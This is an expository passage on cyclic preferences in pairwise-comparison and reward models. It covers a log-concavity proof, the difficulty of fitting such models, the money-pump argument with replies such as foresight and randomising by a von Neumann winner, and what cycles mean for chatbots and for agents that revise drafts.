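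Here is a slightly shorter version of their proof. Let f(A, B) be the probability of choosing A over B, where A and B stand for the options' lists of parameters. If the logarithm of f is concave, then the value of f at the average of several inputs is at least the geometric mean of its values at those inputs.

1. Suppose there is a cycle, so that f(A, B), f(B, C) and f(C, A) are all greater than one half.
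2. Average the three inputs. The first positions hold A, B and C, and so do the second positions, so both average to M = (A + B + C)/3.
3. By concavity, f(M, M) is at least the cube root of f(A, B) × f(B, C) × f(C, A), which is greater than one half.
4. But an option with parameters M must tie with an identical option, so f(M, M) is exactly one half. This is a contradiction.

This makes the General Preference Model harder to fit. If every vector starts at zero, small changes to any one vector leave all the predictions at 50%. A gradient method therefore stops immediately, even though the vectors given above fit the running example exactly. Starting from random vectors avoids this problem, but different starting points may still lead to different fits, and none is guaranteed to be the best. Someone who finds a cycle in the fitted model therefore has to check that it also appears in fits from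 other starting points.

The theorem doesn't cover a model with a separate probability for every pair. Such a model can reproduce any cycle and has a concave log-likelihood, but Makhijani and Ugander point out that it can't predict the result for a pair that nobody has compared.

It also doesn't cover models whose options have known marks. Suppose the probability that an employer chooses one applicant over another is a logistic function of the total weight of the criteria on which that applicant is ahead, minus the total weight of those on which the applicant is behind. The marks are fixed and an analyst fits only the weights, so the log-likelihood is concave. With equal positive weights, the model still produces the cycle in the hiring table. The difficulty arises when a model has to learn the options' positions from the comparisons.

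Losing the guarantee of a best fit probably matters little for language models. A scalar reward model already calculates its scores with a neural network, so its log-likelihood isn't concave in the network's parameters either. The loss matters more in small studies, such as those of sports teams or a short list of products, where a Bradley–Terry fit would be exact and repeatable.

Makhijani and Ugander's model is a noisy version of the majority vote among criteria. Each option has an odd number of hidden marks. The model compares two options mark by mark, with random error in each comparison, and the option that wins more comparisons is chosen. Makhijani and Ugander show that three marks are enough to match any choice probabilities among three options. Chen and Joachims published the Blade-Chest model in 2016 to predict matches and choices. One version adds a difference in scores to a skew-symmetric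 product of vectors, as the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model does. According to Makhijani and Ugander, it improves only modestly on Bradley–Terry when the vectors are short.

### The money pump

Even if a model can represent cycles, an agent may be unwise to act on them. The best-known argument is the money pump, which Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes introduced in 1955. Suppose a woman has a voucher for holiday A. She prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay $10 to exchange any holiday for the one she prefers to it. A dealer offers her C in exchange for A and $10, then B for C and $10, and then A for B and $10. She accepts each time and ends up with her original voucher and $30 less, and the dealer can then repeat the same offers.

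If her preferences came from scores, this couldn't happen. She would pay only to move to a holiday with a higher score, and no series of such moves could bring her back to A.

#### Foresight

One reply is that she would see the dealer's plan and refuse to complete the trades. Suppose the dealing ends as soon as she declines an offer. She knows that she would exchange B for A at the last offer, so if she takes B at the second, she will finish with A. She prefers C to A, so she accepts only the first offer, paying $10 to exchange A for C.

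But foresight does not protect her if the dealer is persistent, as the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in 2000. Suppose the dealer makes three offers whether or not she refuses, each time offering the holiday she prefers to the one she holds. She will accept the last offer whatever she holds. Accepting the second offer therefore moves her final holiday one step further around the cycle, to one she prefers, and the same is true of the first. She correctly foresees that she will finish with A and $30 less, but she accepts all three offers because refusing at any point would lead to something she likes less.

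This argument assumes that she reconsiders at every offer. If she can make a plan and stick to it, she can decide to keep A.

#### Choosing from the whole set

She also knows from the start that all three holidays are available. She could choose one of the three and refuse to exchange it, so the dealer would make no money. She would use her pairwise preferences only when two holidays are on offer.

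The drawback is that her choice between two holidays now depends on whether a third is available. She takes C over A when those are the only two, but may keep A when B is also available. This violates the independence condition in Arrow's theorem, though some people think it is reasonable to give up that condition. She also needs a rule for choosing from a cycle, since her pairwise preferences don't determine which holiday to take.

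#### Randomising

The von Neumann winner is such a rule. Before the draw, an agent that follows it has no reason to pay to swap the lottery for a particular option, because no option beats the lottery more than half the time. If the agent then keeps whatever it draws, the dealer can't exploit it.

Randomness alone doesn't provide this protection. Suppose an agent with the preferences in the running example draws A, then treats the dealer's next offer as a new choice between A and C. The von Neumann winner for two options is the majority's choice, so the agent pays to exchange A for C if the fee is too small to change the majority. It then pays to exchange C for B, and B for A.

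An agent that accepts each offer with the probability in the pairwise model does no better. If the dealer repeats each offer until the agent accepts, one trip around the cycle takes about 4.2 offers instead of three, and the agent loses the same $30. An agent that redrew from the full lottery at every offer would also pay for pointless exchanges. The agent avoids these losses by drawing once from the whole set and keeping the result.

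#### How harmful the cycles are

Bar-Hillel and Margalit conclude that transitivity is a strong requirement but doesn't always override other considerations. They point out that the money pump doesn't apply when an option's value depends on the alternative the person rejects.

The three intransitive dice described earlier are an example. Suppose a player chooses between two dice and must roll her choice against the other. She should choose A over B, B over C and C over A, since each choice wins five times in nine. If the dealer offers to swap her A for C, and she will then roll C against A, the swap has real value. Rolling A against B is a different gamble from rolling A against C, so her preferences over the gambles contain no cycle.

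This reply applies to an agent that plays a von Neumann winner in a real contest, such as a leaderboard that ranks language models by their win rates against rivals. It doesn't apply to a chatbot whose user sees only one response, because the value of that response doesn't depend on what the chatbot might have written instead.

A chatbot that answers each prompt once is safe from cycling because nobody offers it an exchange. An agent that revises its own work is more exposed if it compares each draft with an alternative using a pairwise model and keeps whichever the model prefers. It could replace draft A with C, C with B, and B with A, using computing time on each revision without getting any closer to a final draft. Drawing once from a fixed set of drafts would avoid the loop. Limiting the number of revisions would too, but the final draft would then depend on where the agent stopped.
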